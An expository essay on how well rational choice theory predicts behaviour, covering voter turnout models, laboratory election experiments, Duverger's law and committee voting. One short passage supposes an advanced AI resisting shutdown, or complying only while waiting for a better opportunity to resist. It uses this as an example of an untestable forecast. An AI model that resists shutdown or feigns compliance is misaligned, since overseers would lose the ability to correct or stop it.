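In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a theory's predictive success as the share of actual behavior that fits the theory minus the share of possible behavior that it permits. In this example, utility maximization permits about 89 percent of the possible pairs of purchases, if all splits count equally. If 95 percent of real shoppers pass, the theory scores 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If only 85 percent pass, it scores −0.04, which means that real shoppers fit the theory less often than random purchases would. A theory that permits all behavior, as the trivial utility function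 does, scores zero because everyone passes.

Selten's measure works for theories that divide behavior cleanly into permitted and forbidden, but many economic models are formulas with a few adjustable numbers. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains why the measure fails for these models. A formula's exact predictions usually occupy no area, just as a curve drawn on a page occupies none, so the measure rates the formula as maximally strict. But a curve can wind close to almost every point on the page, and a formula can likewise come close to fitting almost any behavior.

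### How much can a formula fit?

Fudenberg and colleagues measure how closely a model can fit hypothetical behavior. They generate random data sets that obey a few basic rules, fit the model to each one, and divide the model's error by that of a simple baseline. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model can fit everything the rules allow and 1 if it never fits better than the baseline. They use it alongside completeness, the share of the avoidable error on real data that the model removes.

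They applied both measures to an experiment in which people said how much money each of 25 lotteries was worth to them. The basic rules were that an answer must lie between a lottery's two prizes and that a better lottery can't be valued below a worse one. The baseline was the lottery's average payoff. The main model was cumulative prospect theory, a rival of expected utility theory in which agents weigh outcomes by distorted probabilities. Its formula has three adjustable numbers, one that sets how the utility of money curves and two that distort the probabilities. Without those two, it becomes an expected-utility model.

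| Version of the model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| All three numbers | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Probabilities only (two numbers) | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Money and one number for probabilities | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Expected utility (money only) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Prospect theory was 95 percent complete for real people's answers, but it was also 71 percent complete, on average, for random answers, so some of its success comes from flexibility. Expected utility with this bent utility for money rules out much more, and real people did much of what it rules out. So behavior can count against a specific maximizer model, and here it did, although a different utility function might have fit better.

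The number of adjustable parameters in a model doesn't show how flexible it is. In a second test, Fudenberg and colleagues looked at how people play simple games for the first time. One model, a softened maximizer of the Boltzmann type, made the specific and rather crude assumption that players expect their opponent to move at random, and had them usually choose the best reply. It predicted real play better than a rival with the same number of parameters, and was also more restrictive.

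Einsiedler tested three theories with their parameters fixed in advance. She took plausible values from earlier studies and applied them, without refitting, to lotteries over gains from the same experiment. The formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behavior, but fixing the values ruled out most of the rest. Prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it has when fitted to the data, and expected utility kept 85 percent, though its fitted completeness was lower to begin with. The third theory, in which people dread disappointment, kept 3 percent, so nearly all of its fitted version's success came from the fitting. The values from earlier studies also worked less well for losses than for gains.

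### Judging a framework by its models

Defenders of the maximizer model often reply that it is a framework for building models and was never meant to be tested on its own, so people should judge the specific models instead. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, also predicts no motion until a physicist specifies the forces. *rational choice and selfishness* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, compares rational choice to a toolbox that has other tools even if most buyers use only the hammer, which stands for the assumption that people are selfish. *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory* (Cox 1999) instead defends the theory on its record, arguing that some of its distinctive content has been confirmed in politics.

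In *The poverty of rationality*, the economist John Quiggin (2011) argues that people abuse the framework defense. He criticizes the economist Stephen Williamson, who had written that if you think you see irrational behavior, "you just have the wrong model. Think harder." Quiggin replies that by this standard every theory of regular behavior is a rational choice theory, including those Williamson rejects. Yet when economists demand that others build their models on rationality, he says, they mean something much stronger, usually that agents are far-sighted and self-interested. When evidence goes against this stronger version, they fall back on the one that fits any regular behavior.

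A commenter on Quiggin's post objected that modelers don't have to choose between assuming that people are simply selfish and assuming that they want whatever would fit their behavior. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, for example, built rational choice models whose assumptions about what people want come from psychological and social research on identity.

That suggests the framework defense holds only if someone commits to a specific model, including what the agent wants and believes, before seeing the behavior that will test it, and if the framework is judged by the models that fail as well as those that succeed. Physicists meet this condition with Newton's law because they can measure gravity in one setting and use the result in another. Einsiedler's test is a modest version of it. A theorist who adds a duty to vote only because people vote hasn't met the condition, though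 the duty may be real, and including it could be justified if it predicted something else.

A forecaster who says that an advanced AI will resist shutdown is adding to the bare maximizer model the assumption that the AI wants something it would lose by being shut down. To make the forecast testable, the forecaster should say which AIs it applies to, in what circumstances, and what they want. If such an AI then shuts down without resistance, it may have valued obedience after all or been waiting for a better opportunity to resist, but either explanation needs evidence other than the shutdown itself.

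## What did it take to make the theory fit voter turnout?

Political scientists have spent decades adding preferences, beliefs and decision rules to the maximizer model so that it would predict that people vote. The trouble goes back to *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), in which the economist Anthony Downs treated voting as a matter of costs and benefits. On this view a person votes only if

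pB > C

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is the benefit to her if her side wins, and C is what she gives up by voting, mostly time and trouble. This comparison, known as the calculus of voting, applies the expected-utility formula to voting and abstaining. Voting raises her chance of getting B by p, but she gives up C for certain.

Suppose p is 8 in a billion and voting costs the equivalent of $1. Then voting is worthwhile only if B exceeds $1 ÷ 0.000000008, or $125 million. Hardly anyone would gain that much from a change of president, so the theory predicts that nearly everyone will stay at home, yet well over a hundred million Americans vote. Palfrey (2005) recalls in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* that the political scientist Morris Fiorina called this "the paradox that ate rational choice theory". Donald Green and Ian Shapiro also discuss it in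 their wider critique of the theory.

Even p, the chance that one vote is decisive, depends on an auxiliary assumption. Dowding, in *Is it Rational to Vote?* (2005), reports estimates for US presidential elections that run from 6 in 100,000 down to 1 in 10⁹⁰. The high estimate assumes that each voter is equally likely to choose either candidate. The low one assumes a 49.9 percent chance of choosing one of them, and among a hundred million voters even that small bias makes a tie all but impossible. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), find the low figure implausible because several presidential elections have been very close. They assume instead that a forecaster expects each of two candidates to get between 47 and 53 percent of the vote, which makes p about 1/(0.12n), where n is the number of voters. With a million voters, someone who stands to gain $10,000 from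 the result has an expected gain from voting of about 8 cents.

### Adding a sense of duty

In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook changed the rule to

pB + D > C

D is the satisfaction a person gets from voting, whoever wins. It can come from doing a civic duty, affirming allegiance to the political system or standing up for a party. Since pB is close to zero in a large election, the rule amounts to voting if D > C, when the satisfaction of voting outweighs the trouble.

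If the only evidence about D is whether people vote, the D term can fit any turnout, because the modeler can assign a large D to everyone who voted and a small one to everyone who didn't. This is ad hoc preference fitting, which means adding or changing an agent's supposed preferences after seeing its behavior so that the behavior counts as optimal. It works like the trivial utility function that fits any agent, but it is easier to miss because a sense of duty is a believable motive.

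In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, a short retrospective on the original article, Ordeshook (2006) writes that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that people respond to how competitive an election is, and admits that their data on this were weak. The duty term got the attention instead, and raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by "rendering the concept of rationality a tautology". He replies that people accept a growling stomach as a reason to enter a restaurant and nobody calls that a tautology, so he sees no reason to treat a private satisfaction from voting differently.

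We can find out whether someone is hungry without watching whether she walks into a restaurant. We can ask when she last ate, or check other things that hunger predicts, such as how much she would pay for a sandwich. A sense of duty to vote also needs evidence besides voting itself, and surveys provide some. The political theorist Brian Barry reanalyzed Riker and Ordeshook's data and found that the closeness of an election mattered most to people who felt little obligation to vote. Stephen Knack found that rain kept people at home only if they had a weak sense of civic duty. Dowding cites both results and calls it "simply false" that a model with a duty term makes no predictions.

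Barry nonetheless thought that the duty term made an economic model redundant. If people vote for reasons unconnected with the result, a calculation about the result explains very little. The survey evidence doesn't refute this objection, because a forecaster who knew how strongly people felt a duty to vote, and that inconvenience discourages voting, could have predicted Knack's result without multiplying the probability of changing the result by the benefit of doing so.

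A fixed sense of duty also can't explain why more people vote in close elections. Edlin and colleagues point out that the theory becomes tautological if one assumes that duty is stronger when the race is close. The desire to express support for a favorite can't by itself explain why some supporters of the third party in a British constituency switch to one of the two leading candidates.

### A different rule, different beliefs

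In *The Paradox of Not Voting* (1974), John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina instead dropped the assumption that voters maximize expected utility. They proposed that voters follow a rule called minimax regret, choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest, without weighing probabilities. Suppose a win is worth $100 to someone and voting costs $1. If she votes and it makes no difference, she regrets losing $1. If she stays at home and her vote would have decided the election, she regrets losing $99. So she votes, however unlikely it is that her vote would be decisive.

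This rule accounts for high turnout, but most of its new predictions are wrong. Because it ignores probabilities, it implies that turnout shouldn't depend on how close the race is. It also implies that someone indifferent between the two main parties should vote if a hated party with no chance enters the race. The economist Gordon Tullock replied that his favorite candidate for president was himself, so the rule would have him always vote and write in his own name. The rule also fails outside voting. People who acted to avoid their worst possible regret would all insure against floods and earthquakes, but Geys notes in *‘Rational’ Theories of Voter Turnout* (2006) that most people don't, even when the insurance costs less than it pays out on average.

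Another suggestion is that voters maximize expected utility but overestimate their chance of deciding an election. Surveys by the political scientist André Blais found that people do overestimate it greatly. Dowding answers that even their inflated estimates are small, and that few people mention this chance when asked why they vote. If voters relied on exaggerated odds, turnout should also be higher in local elections, where one vote is more likely to decide the result, but it is usually higher in national ones.

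### Voting for other people's benefit

Edlin and colleagues kept the calculation and changed what B contains. Suppose a jurisdiction has N people, and the voter believes that her candidate would make each of them better off by an average of S dollars. She gives a stranger's dollar a weight of α compared with her own. Ignoring her own gain, which hardly matters in a large election, her expected benefit from voting is

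pB = α × N × S / (0.12n)

A bigger electorate lowers a voter's chance of deciding the election but raises the number of people who would benefit, and these effects cancel out. If a third of the population votes and S is $10, a vote is worth $10 × 3 / 0.12 = $250 to society. Someone who gives strangers a tenth of the weight she gives herself would value that at $25, and would vote if voting cost her less than that.

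The model predicts that turnout should rise with an election's closeness and importance but barely change with the size of the electorate. It also predicts that generous people should vote more than selfish ones, and that people should choose the candidate they think better for the country, even if another would benefit them somewhat more. In two laboratory experiments by James Fowler, voters behaved more altruistically than nonvoters, as the model predicts. The model also fits surveys showing that people's votes follow their views of the national interest more closely than their own finances, but this was known long before the model existed. The evidence on electorate size is unclear, since Dowding counts seven studies that find higher turnout in smaller electorates and six that don't.

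This is a better fix than adding a duty term that doesn't depend on p. It requires altruism to respond to p in a definite way, so its predictions about close elections can be wrong. Edlin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test it rigorously.

### Groups and ethical voters

Voting could also be worthwhile for a group even if it isn't for any one member. A union or a church can swing an election, and politicians may reward it for its support. But each member still does best by staying home while the others vote. In early group models, members vote anyway because they enjoy feeling loyal, an assumption Geys considers as ad hoc as the original duty term.

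Later theories explain where the motive comes from. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman treat voting as a norm that group members enforce on one another. Their theory predicts higher turnout where members meet often, where being shunned would hurt more, and where people can easily see who voted. Experiments show that turnout rises when players identify with a group or can see their allies voting. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, discuss research by Patricia Funk on postal voting, which makes voting easier but seems to reduce the satisfaction people get from it. That would make sense if part of the satisfaction comes from being seen at the polling station.

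In ethical-voter models, people get satisfaction from following whatever rule would be best if everyone followed it. Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin apply this to each side of an election separately, so supporters of a policy follow the rule that would be best for its supporters if they all followed it. Following that rule sometimes means staying at home. If the other side is tiny, a few votes are enough to win, and it would be wasteful for every supporter to turn out. The theory therefore predicts low turnout in lopsided contests, whereas a model with an ordinary duty to vote predicts the same turnout however lopsided the contest is.

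### Elections in a laboratory

The calculations so far treat p as given, but it depends on what other people do. If everyone stayed at home because one vote is useless, a single vote would decide the election. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal therefore modeled turnout as a game. In 1983 they found equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody would gain by changing their own decision, with turnout close to 100 percent even among millions of voters. This model assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and costs. When they dropped that assumption in 1985, predicted turnout in large electorates collapsed again.

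The theory does make exact predictions for small electorates, and experimenters can set B and C in a laboratory. In an early experiment by Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans, with 12 to 28 voters, turnout in winner-take-all elections fell from about 50 to about 20 percent as players gained experience. Palfrey considers this experiment almost useless for testing how the voting rule or electorate size affects turnout, because the game has many equilibria and players may not know which to expect.

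Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, chose voting costs that leave only one equilibrium. They used electorates of 3, 9, 27 and 51 people. The larger side had one more supporter than the smaller side in some elections, called toss-ups, and twice as many in others, called landslides. Each player knew her own cost of voting but not anyone else's. In the nine-person elections, each member of the winning side got 105 points and each member of the losing side got 5, and costs were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 55 points.

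A vote that makes or breaks a tie is then worth 50 points, because it moves a player halfway from losing to winning. She should vote if her cost is less than 50 points times the chance that her vote makes or breaks a tie. For the smaller side in a nine-person toss-up, that chance is about 51 percent in equilibrium. Players on that side should vote when their cost is below 25.3 points, which gives a turnout of 25.3 / 55 = 46 percent. At the same payoffs, predicted turnout is about 24 percent in a 51-person toss-up.

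Three directional predictions held:

- Turnout fell as the electorate grew.
- It was higher in toss-ups than in landslides.
- Supporters of the less popular side voted at higher rates, because each of them was more likely to matter.

The last result is the most impressive, since few people would guess it without the theory. Turnout was close to the predicted level with nine voters, but it was lower than predicted in the smallest electorates and higher in the largest.

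In *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, Kuo and Wang (2013) repeated the nine-person elections with 108 students in Taiwan. Before learning their actual cost of voting, players had to name the highest cost at which they would vote.

| Contest and side | Predicted turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide, smaller side | 41.3% | 51.5% |
| Landslide, larger side | 37.4% | 41.7% |
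| Toss-up, smaller side | 46.0% | 59.4% |
| Toss-up, larger side | 45.2% | 52.0% |

The effects of closeness and of being the underdog appeared again, but turnout levels were 4 to 13 percentage points too high. Individual players also fit the predictions less consistently than the averages did. Between 57 and 68 percent of players showed the predicted effects, while someone choosing at random would respond to closeness in the right direction about half the time.

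Results from other laboratories are mixed. Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) broadly confirmed the closeness and underdog predictions. But in *What makes voters turn out*, players were more likely to vote the more confident they were that their side would win, even when they expected a landslide. Someone who votes only to change the result should do the opposite.

Levine and Palfrey explain the theory's errors in predicting the level of turnout with noisy best response, in which players make Boltzmann-style mistakes and expect others to make them too. Pure noise would produce a turnout of 50 percent, so adding some noise raises predicted turnout where the theory predicts less than half and lowers it where the theory predicts more. Noise therefore accounts for both underprediction and overprediction, although in Kuo and Wang's data it explained only part of the excess turnout.

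As Levine and Palfrey add, noise can account for substantial turnout in very large elections. But a noisy voter with almost no chance of deciding the election responds only to her costs, so whether the race is close should make no difference to her.

### Does the theory predict changes better than levels?

Many defenders of the calculus of voting concede that it can't predict how many people will vote. Bernard Grofman argues that it should be judged on how well it predicts changes in turnout. Turnout should rise when an election is closer or more important, and fall when voting is more trouble. An unexplained D could then stand for whatever keeps turnout high in general, while p, B and C explain why it changes.

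Several findings appear to support the theory. Blais reviewed 33 studies, 28 of which suggest that closer elections raise turnout. Dowding also cites evidence that turnout falls when people live farther from the polling station or have to apply to register, and rises when elections are at weekends.

There is solid evidence that fewer people vote when voting is harder, but it gives little support to the maximizer model in particular. The simple baseline, that people do less of something when it gets harder, predicts the same result. The closeness of an election is a better test because the model includes a specific reason for it to affect turnout, which is that a closer race raises p, the probability that one vote decides the outcome.

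Kaplow and Kominers give several reasons to doubt that explanation. In the 2008 presidential election, one vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result in a handful of states, and less than 1 in a billion in a number of others. Turnout differed far less than these odds did. This is a problem for the altruistic model too. In a country of 300 million, the voter who expected a benefit of $10 per person and gave strangers a tenth of her own weight would value her vote at $30 in the first group of states and at less than 30 cents in the second. People with other reasons to vote would still turn out in the safe states, but the difference in turnout should have been large if many voters were making this calculation.

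Close races also attract more publicity, campaign spending and door-knocking, any of which could raise turnout even if no voter thinks about p. Field experiments help separate these explanations. Kaplow and Kominers report that Alan Gerber and colleagues found in such experiments that how close people thought an election was had essentially no effect on whether they voted. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz compared the idea that closeness raises one's chance of being decisive to the idea that being tall raises a man's risk of hitting his head on the moon, since the chance is negligible either way.

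So the defense is only partly right. The theory usually predicts the direction of changes in turnout correctly, but it does worse at predicting levels. In real elections, its most distinctive prediction may come true for a reason that isn't in the model. If so, a forecaster who relied on the theory would be wrong wherever closeness and campaigning didn't go together. The calculation does better in the laboratory, where one vote in a group of nine matters about half the time and players can see the consequences.

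### When is it fair to revise a preference?

People do have preferences that modelers overlook, so a model would be worse if modelers could never add preferences to it. Geys suggests treating a theory of expressive voting as tautological unless it explains why some people want to express a preference and others don't. More generally, a modeler should keep a new preference only if two conditions are met. First, evidence other than the behavior that prompted the revision must establish who has the preference and how strong it is. Second, the revised model must make a further prediction that could fail, and that prediction must do better than a simple baseline.

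A duty term inferred from turnout breaks this rule. Duty measured in a survey and used to predict whom the rain will deter satisfies the first part, though a simple baseline may predict the rain result just as well. Minimax regret was a fair attempt because Ferejohn and Fiorina committed to a definite decision rule, but it failed its tests and should be dropped. Altruism is a fair revision if the modeler measures a voter's generosity by something like her gifts to charity, but it is ad hoc if the modeler chooses α to match turnout.

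Kuo and Wang's revision of the theory has not yet been tested. To explain the high turnout in their elections, they supposed that players get extra pleasure from winning or tying as the underdog, and estimated that this pleasure was worth 16.71 points. They had some reason to suppose this, since players responded to past wins and ties only when they had been on the smaller side. But that evidence and the estimate both came from the elections they were trying to explain. A proper test would keep the value at 16.71, change the prizes or the sizes of the two sides, and predict the turnout before new players vote.

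## How well did rational choice theory do across politics?

*Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), by the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, is the best-known attack on the theory's record. Only one chapter is about turnout. The book also reviews research on legislatures, how candidates compete for votes, and collective action, in which people contribute to a cause that will benefit them whether they contribute or not. Green and Shapiro chose these subjects because the theory's supporters had done their most sophisticated work on them, so successful predictions should have been easiest to find there.

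They found a great deal of mathematics but, in Cox's summary, argued that the theory had produced virtually no new propositions about politics that had survived careful testing. They thought people's pursuit of their own advantage might explain part of what happens in every area of politics. They blamed the poor record on the ambition to build a universal theory, and recommended more modest generalizations.

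### How a theory survives bad evidence

Green and Shapiro described several habits that protect a theory from its failures. One is revising the theory to fit facts already known, as when theorists added a sense of duty to their explanation of voting once they knew that millions of people vote.

Research on candidates shows how rational choice theory can fit opposite results. In the simplest model, two candidates who care only about winning move toward the voter in the middle of the political spectrum, because whoever is closer to that voter gets a majority. Real candidates often stay well apart, as they do in other models where candidates also care about policy and are unsure where the middle is. Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, quotes the book's criticism that different assumptions about goals, patience and attitudes to risk can yield "diametrically opposing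 predictions". Unless a theorist says beforehand which assumptions apply, the prediction is too vague to be proved wrong.

The problem is worse when nobody can check the assumptions. In their chapter *Spatial theories of electoral competition*, Green and Shapiro object to models that depend on unobservable quantities, such as how much a candidate dislikes risk. A researcher who can't measure that dislike can always assume it was whatever the result required.

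Another habit is to look only for confirming cases. *Political Pseudoscience*, a New Atlantis review of a later book by Shapiro, quotes his complaint about "scouring the political landscape for confirming illustrations". For example, William Riker and others looked for legislatures whose majority preferences run in a circle, like those of the three-person company board, and found a few apparent cycles in the history of the US Congress. But a few examples can't show that cycles are common unless someone also counts the votes without one.

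Theorists can also exclude the subjects on which the theory fails. Some responded to the turnout problem by saying that the theory doesn't apply when so little is at stake. That might be true, but Green and Shapiro call such a restriction arbitrary if the only reason for it is that the theory failed there. A forecaster needs to know where the theory will work before trying it.

### Was the standard too high?

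Replies to Green and Shapiro's book filled a double issue of the journal *Critical Review*. Friedman (1996) republished the issue as a book, *The Rational Choice Controversy*, with a rejoinder by Green and Shapiro. He thought the debate supported their claim that the theory had produced no novel findings that held up, provided one accepted their definition of such a finding.

Many of the contributors didn't accept Green and Shapiro's criticism. Morris Fiorina, who had helped invent the minimax-regret account of voting, replied that by their standards hardly anyone in political science had made an empirical contribution. This may be a fair complaint about how Green and Shapiro treated their colleagues, but it doesn't help anyone using the theory to forecast. If every method in a field predicts badly, a forecaster should be less confident in all of them. The standards aren't impossible to meet,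 because Green and others have since run field experiments on what gets people to vote.

Dennis Chong conceded that rational choice theory had only modest predictive success. He defended it as an explanation of how people act when their choices depend on one another's, and as a source of interesting research questions. An explanation can be valuable even if it predicts little. Natural selection explains why a species has the traits it has, but it rarely lets biologists predict how the species will change. But people use the maximizer model to predict how advanced AI will behave, so rational choice theory's modest predictive success matters more here than its value as an explanation or a source of questions.

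Several critics objected that Green and Shapiro offered no rival theory. Johnson argues that researchers can judge a research tradition only by comparing it with another. When a model fails, he says, they should suspect that they misjudged the actors' goals or situation and try again, but keep the assumption that people are rational. Green and Shapiro had already addressed the objection in their book, saying it could only mean that they had "no theory of comparable generality or range", and they listed norms, culture, psychology and institutions as possible explanations.

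Green and Shapiro are right that nobody needs a general theory to show that a forecast is bad. A weather model that does worse than the average for the time of year is poor, even if nobody has a better one. They proposed to credit a rational choice explanation only to the extent that the alternative it had beaten was credible, which is similar to requiring it to beat a good baseline.

But Johnson has a stronger argument about where the theory applies. If self-interest explains some political behavior and social norms explain the rest, predicting a new case requires knowing which will dominate, and a list of possible explanations doesn't settle that. His example is research by Green and Jonathan Cowden on white Americans' opposition to busing, the court-ordered transport of children to schools farther away to end racial segregation. Self-interest had little effect on people's opinions of busing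 but a significant effect on whether they protested against it. Green and Cowden's explanation is that people think differently when they form opinions than when they decide whether to act, which Johnson considers inadequate.

Johnson's own sketch of a rational choice account has a different weakness, which is that he put it together after seeing the result. He suggests that giving an opinion in a survey takes little effort, that it may impress family and friends, and that people may fear the government will interfere with them next. All of this is plausible, but if self-interest had also strongly affected opinions, a rational choice theorist could have explained that even more easily.

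Ferejohn and Satz defend the search for a universal theory but allow that a single account of what causes action may hold only for certain kinds of choice. Cox instead argues that the theory has confirmed content of its own. He adds that the book was better designed to illustrate faults in method than to show that the theory had contributed nothing. A survey of bad studies can't rule out good ones, so his reply depends on whether good studies exist.

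### Deserting the candidate in third place

One good candidate comes from Cox's specialty. In the 1950s the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that elections tend to produce two-party competition when each district has one seat and the candidate with the most votes wins, which became known as Duverger's law. One reason is strategic voting, which means voting for someone other than one's favorite to get a better result.

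Suppose 4 voters prefer A, then B, then C. Another 4 prefer B, then A, then C, and 6 prefer C. If everyone votes for their favorite, C wins with 6 votes, even though 8 of the 14 voters like C least. If A's supporters switch to B, B wins by 8 to 6. The maximizer model predicts a switch like this once people know who is likely to finish third, because a vote for that candidate almost never changes the result. Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran experiments with electorates like this. The candidate in C's position usually won when voters had no polls or past results to go by, but much less often when they had polls.

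This calculation uses the same tiny probabilities that made turnout hard for the theory to predict, but they matter less here. A voter already at the polling station needs no extra time or effort to vote for B instead of A, so even a tiny chance of deciding the election can determine her choice, unless she gets some satisfaction from supporting her favorite.

In the 1990s Cox extended the argument to districts with more than one seat. Suppose each voter has one vote, and the M candidates with the most votes win the M seats. A vote can change the result only by affecting who gets the last seat. Voters should therefore abandon hopeless candidates, and may also abandon those certain to win, which leaves at most M + 1 serious candidates. This is called the M + 1 rule, and it gives Duverger's two candidates when there is one seat. Japan long elected its lower house this way, mostly from districts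 with three to five seats, and Steven Reed found that the number of serious candidates tended toward M + 1.

Reed published his finding in 1990, before Cox published his general derivation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the theory transferred to a different kind of election. Parties could also produce the pattern by learning not to run hopeless candidates, even if voters never thought strategically.

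Thomas Fujiwara's study of mayoral elections in Brazil separates these explanations better. Cities with fewer than 200,000 registered voters hold one round of voting, while larger ones hold a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody gets a majority. Where there may be a runoff, a first-round vote for the candidate in third place is less likely to be wasted, because that candidate only needs to reach second place to stay in the race. Fujiwara compared cities just below and just above the threshold and found that the single round caused voters to switch from third-placed candidates to the top two. The effect was stronger in close races, and differences in the number or type of candidates couldn't explain the effect.

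This is probably the theory's best result outside the laboratory. The change in voting follows from a specific claim about when a vote matters, and there is little other reason for people to vote differently in cities just above and just below a threshold. Still, the theory predicts only the direction of the effect. If everyone voted strategically, a candidate clearly in third place should lose almost all support. Cox's theory allows three strong candidates only if voters can't tell which of two will finish second, so the third should get either nearly as many votes as the second or hardly any. In many real constituencies, the third candidate's vote falls in between. A forecaster who assumed that every voter was a strategic maximizer would predict far too few votes for third parties.

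### Five people and a blackboard

Fiorina and the economist Charles Plott expected theories of committee decisions to fail when they began testing them in the 1970s. Hersch and Houser quote them in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott* as having suspected that such models "had little to recommend them other than logical rigor". Some of the models worked in the pilot experiments, so the two researchers tried to find out which ones worked and when.

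In the experiment Palfrey (2014) describes in *Experiments in Political Economy*, 65 five-person committees each had to choose a point on a blackboard. The two directions on the board stood for two policies, such as defense spending and tax rates, though the experimenters didn't label them. Each member had a favorite point and earned less money the farther the committee's choice was from it. The committee started at a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose a new point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and the meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

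The main prediction was that the committee would choose the core, a point that no majority would vote to replace. With five members who have different favorite points, a core exists only if one member's favorite lies on a straight line between the favorites of two other members, and also on a straight line between the favorites of the remaining two.

Fiorina and Plott compared sixteen theories and found that the core predicted outcomes best. In one series of ten committees, the core was at (61,69) and the average choice was (60,72). Only three of the ten committees chose the core exactly, as did seven of forty in another series, but most choices were near it. Choices were closer to the core when more money was at stake. The result held when other researchers gave members different kinds of preferences or made them vote on one policy at a time. Plott later replicated it with committees of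 23 to 45 people.

So the theory predicted where a committee would end up, though there was no accepted theory of who would make which proposal or how each member would vote. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win without knowing its moves. Fiorina and Plott also knew the members' goals, much as the programmers knew Deep Blue's, because they paid the members according to a schedule they had written themselves.

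But the committee members didn't care only about money. In an experiment by Mark Isaac and Plott, the core predicted the choices of three-person committees very well. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller noticed that the core in that experiment also gave everyone a reasonable payoff, so they designed another in which the fair outcome and the core differed. Eight out of ten committees chose the fair outcome. A forecaster who had concluded from the first experiment that committees choose the core would have been wrong about most committees in the second.

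Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein proposed an explanation that doesn't involve fairness, in which people don't bother to form a majority against an outcome unless each of them would gain more than some threshold amount. They estimated the threshold from their own experiment, and it transferred well to earlier experiments by other researchers. For Eavey and Miller's experiment, their theory allowed only two outcomes, the core and the fair one, and every committee chose one of these. But it didn't explain why four times as many committees chose the fair outcome as chose the core. The theory is also informative only if the threshold is small, because a large enough threshold allows every outcome.

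### Was majority rule supposed to be chaotic?

A small change in one member's favorite point can eliminate the core. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey proved that without a core, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other. Suppose three legislators are dividing £100. Two of them can agree to take £50 each, but the third can then offer one of them £60 and keep £40. The legislator now left out can make a better offer to one of the others, and so on without end. Many political scientists took McKelvey's result to mean that without a core, any outcome is possible.

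Fiorina and Plott tested this too. In one series, they moved one member's favorite point slightly, just enough to eliminate the core. The committees' choices still clustered much as before, and they varied less than half as much as choices in an earlier series that had a core but paid members little.

The prediction of chaos therefore failed, although McKelvey's theorem is correct. The theorem describes which policies a majority would prefer to which others. It includes no assumption about what people will propose or when they will stop making proposals. Forecasting chaos from it requires the further assumption that people will keep exploiting every possible majority.

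Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast offered an influential explanation of why real legislatures are more stable than this. Legislative rules limit who can propose what, so an outcome can be stable even if a majority would prefer something else. This is surely part of the answer, but it can't explain why Fiorina and Plott's committees were stable, where any member could propose any point.

Theories designed to replace the core had mixed results. McKelvey and colleagues proposed one in which possible majorities bid for members. It did fairly well when committees chose points on a plane, but McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook clearly refuted it in an experiment with a short list of options. Another theory predicts that the choice will fall in the uncovered set, which consists of the options that can defeat every other option directly or through one intermediate vote. Many outcomes from the old experiments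 fall there. But when there is no core, this set often contains a large share of the efficient outcomes, so Palfrey calls its predictions "rather nebulous". Selten's measure of predictive success would penalize a theory for allowing so many outcomes.

### The power to decide what people vote on

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of agenda control, the power to decide what others may vote on. Suppose an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes one to voters. If they reject it, the budget falls back to zero. The voter in the middle wants £10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She will accept anything up to £20 million, because £20 million is no worse for her than zero. If the fallback were £4 million, she would accept only up to £16 million. So the model predicts, surprisingly, that a lower fallback leads to a higher budget.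 Romer and Rosenthal found evidence of this in school-budget referendums in Oregon.

In the laboratory, Eavey and Miller found that people with this power got outcomes that favored them, as the model predicts. But they usually offered the others much more than the minimum a majority should accept. The model also implies that someone who can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer should do better than someone who can make another if the first is rejected, but the experiments found no difference. Palfrey compares these results to the ultimatum game, in which people also tend to offer more than a payoff maximizer would. He cautions that the players were inexperienced and could argue at length, so a persuasive person might have had an advantage unrelated to the rules.

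In another experiment, Roger Kormendi and Plott gave one committee member the power to block proposals, which expanded the core from a single point to a line between the old core and that member's favorite point. Outcomes fell close to the predicted line, including when the experimenters gave the power to a different member. This is stronger evidence than one successful forecast because the theory predicted how outcomes would change when the rules did.

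The order of votes can matter as well. Suppose voter 1 prefers A, then B, then C. Voter 2 prefers B, then C, then A, and voter 3 prefers C, then A, then B. They vote first between A and B, and then between the winner and C. If everyone votes for the option they prefer at each stage, A beats B and then loses to C, which voter 1 likes least. If voter 1 thinks ahead, they will vote for B in the first round, because B, unlike A, can beat C.

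People often don't think ahead like this. Plott and Michael Levine tested committees of 21 people choosing among five options. If everyone had known everyone else's preferences and thought ahead, the same option would have won whatever the order of votes. Plott and Levine predicted the results with a mixture of three simple rules, in which a voter compares groups of options by the best option in each, the worst, or the average. They estimated how common each rule was from pilot experiments, then designed new agendas to produce particular winners. This worked in every committee except the only one allowed a practice vote on later choices, which chose the option that farsighted voters would have chosen.

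They had also tried the method on their own flying club when it had to choose which planes to buy. They designed a voting procedure to produce the outcome they wanted, and it did, though a majority would have preferred another option.

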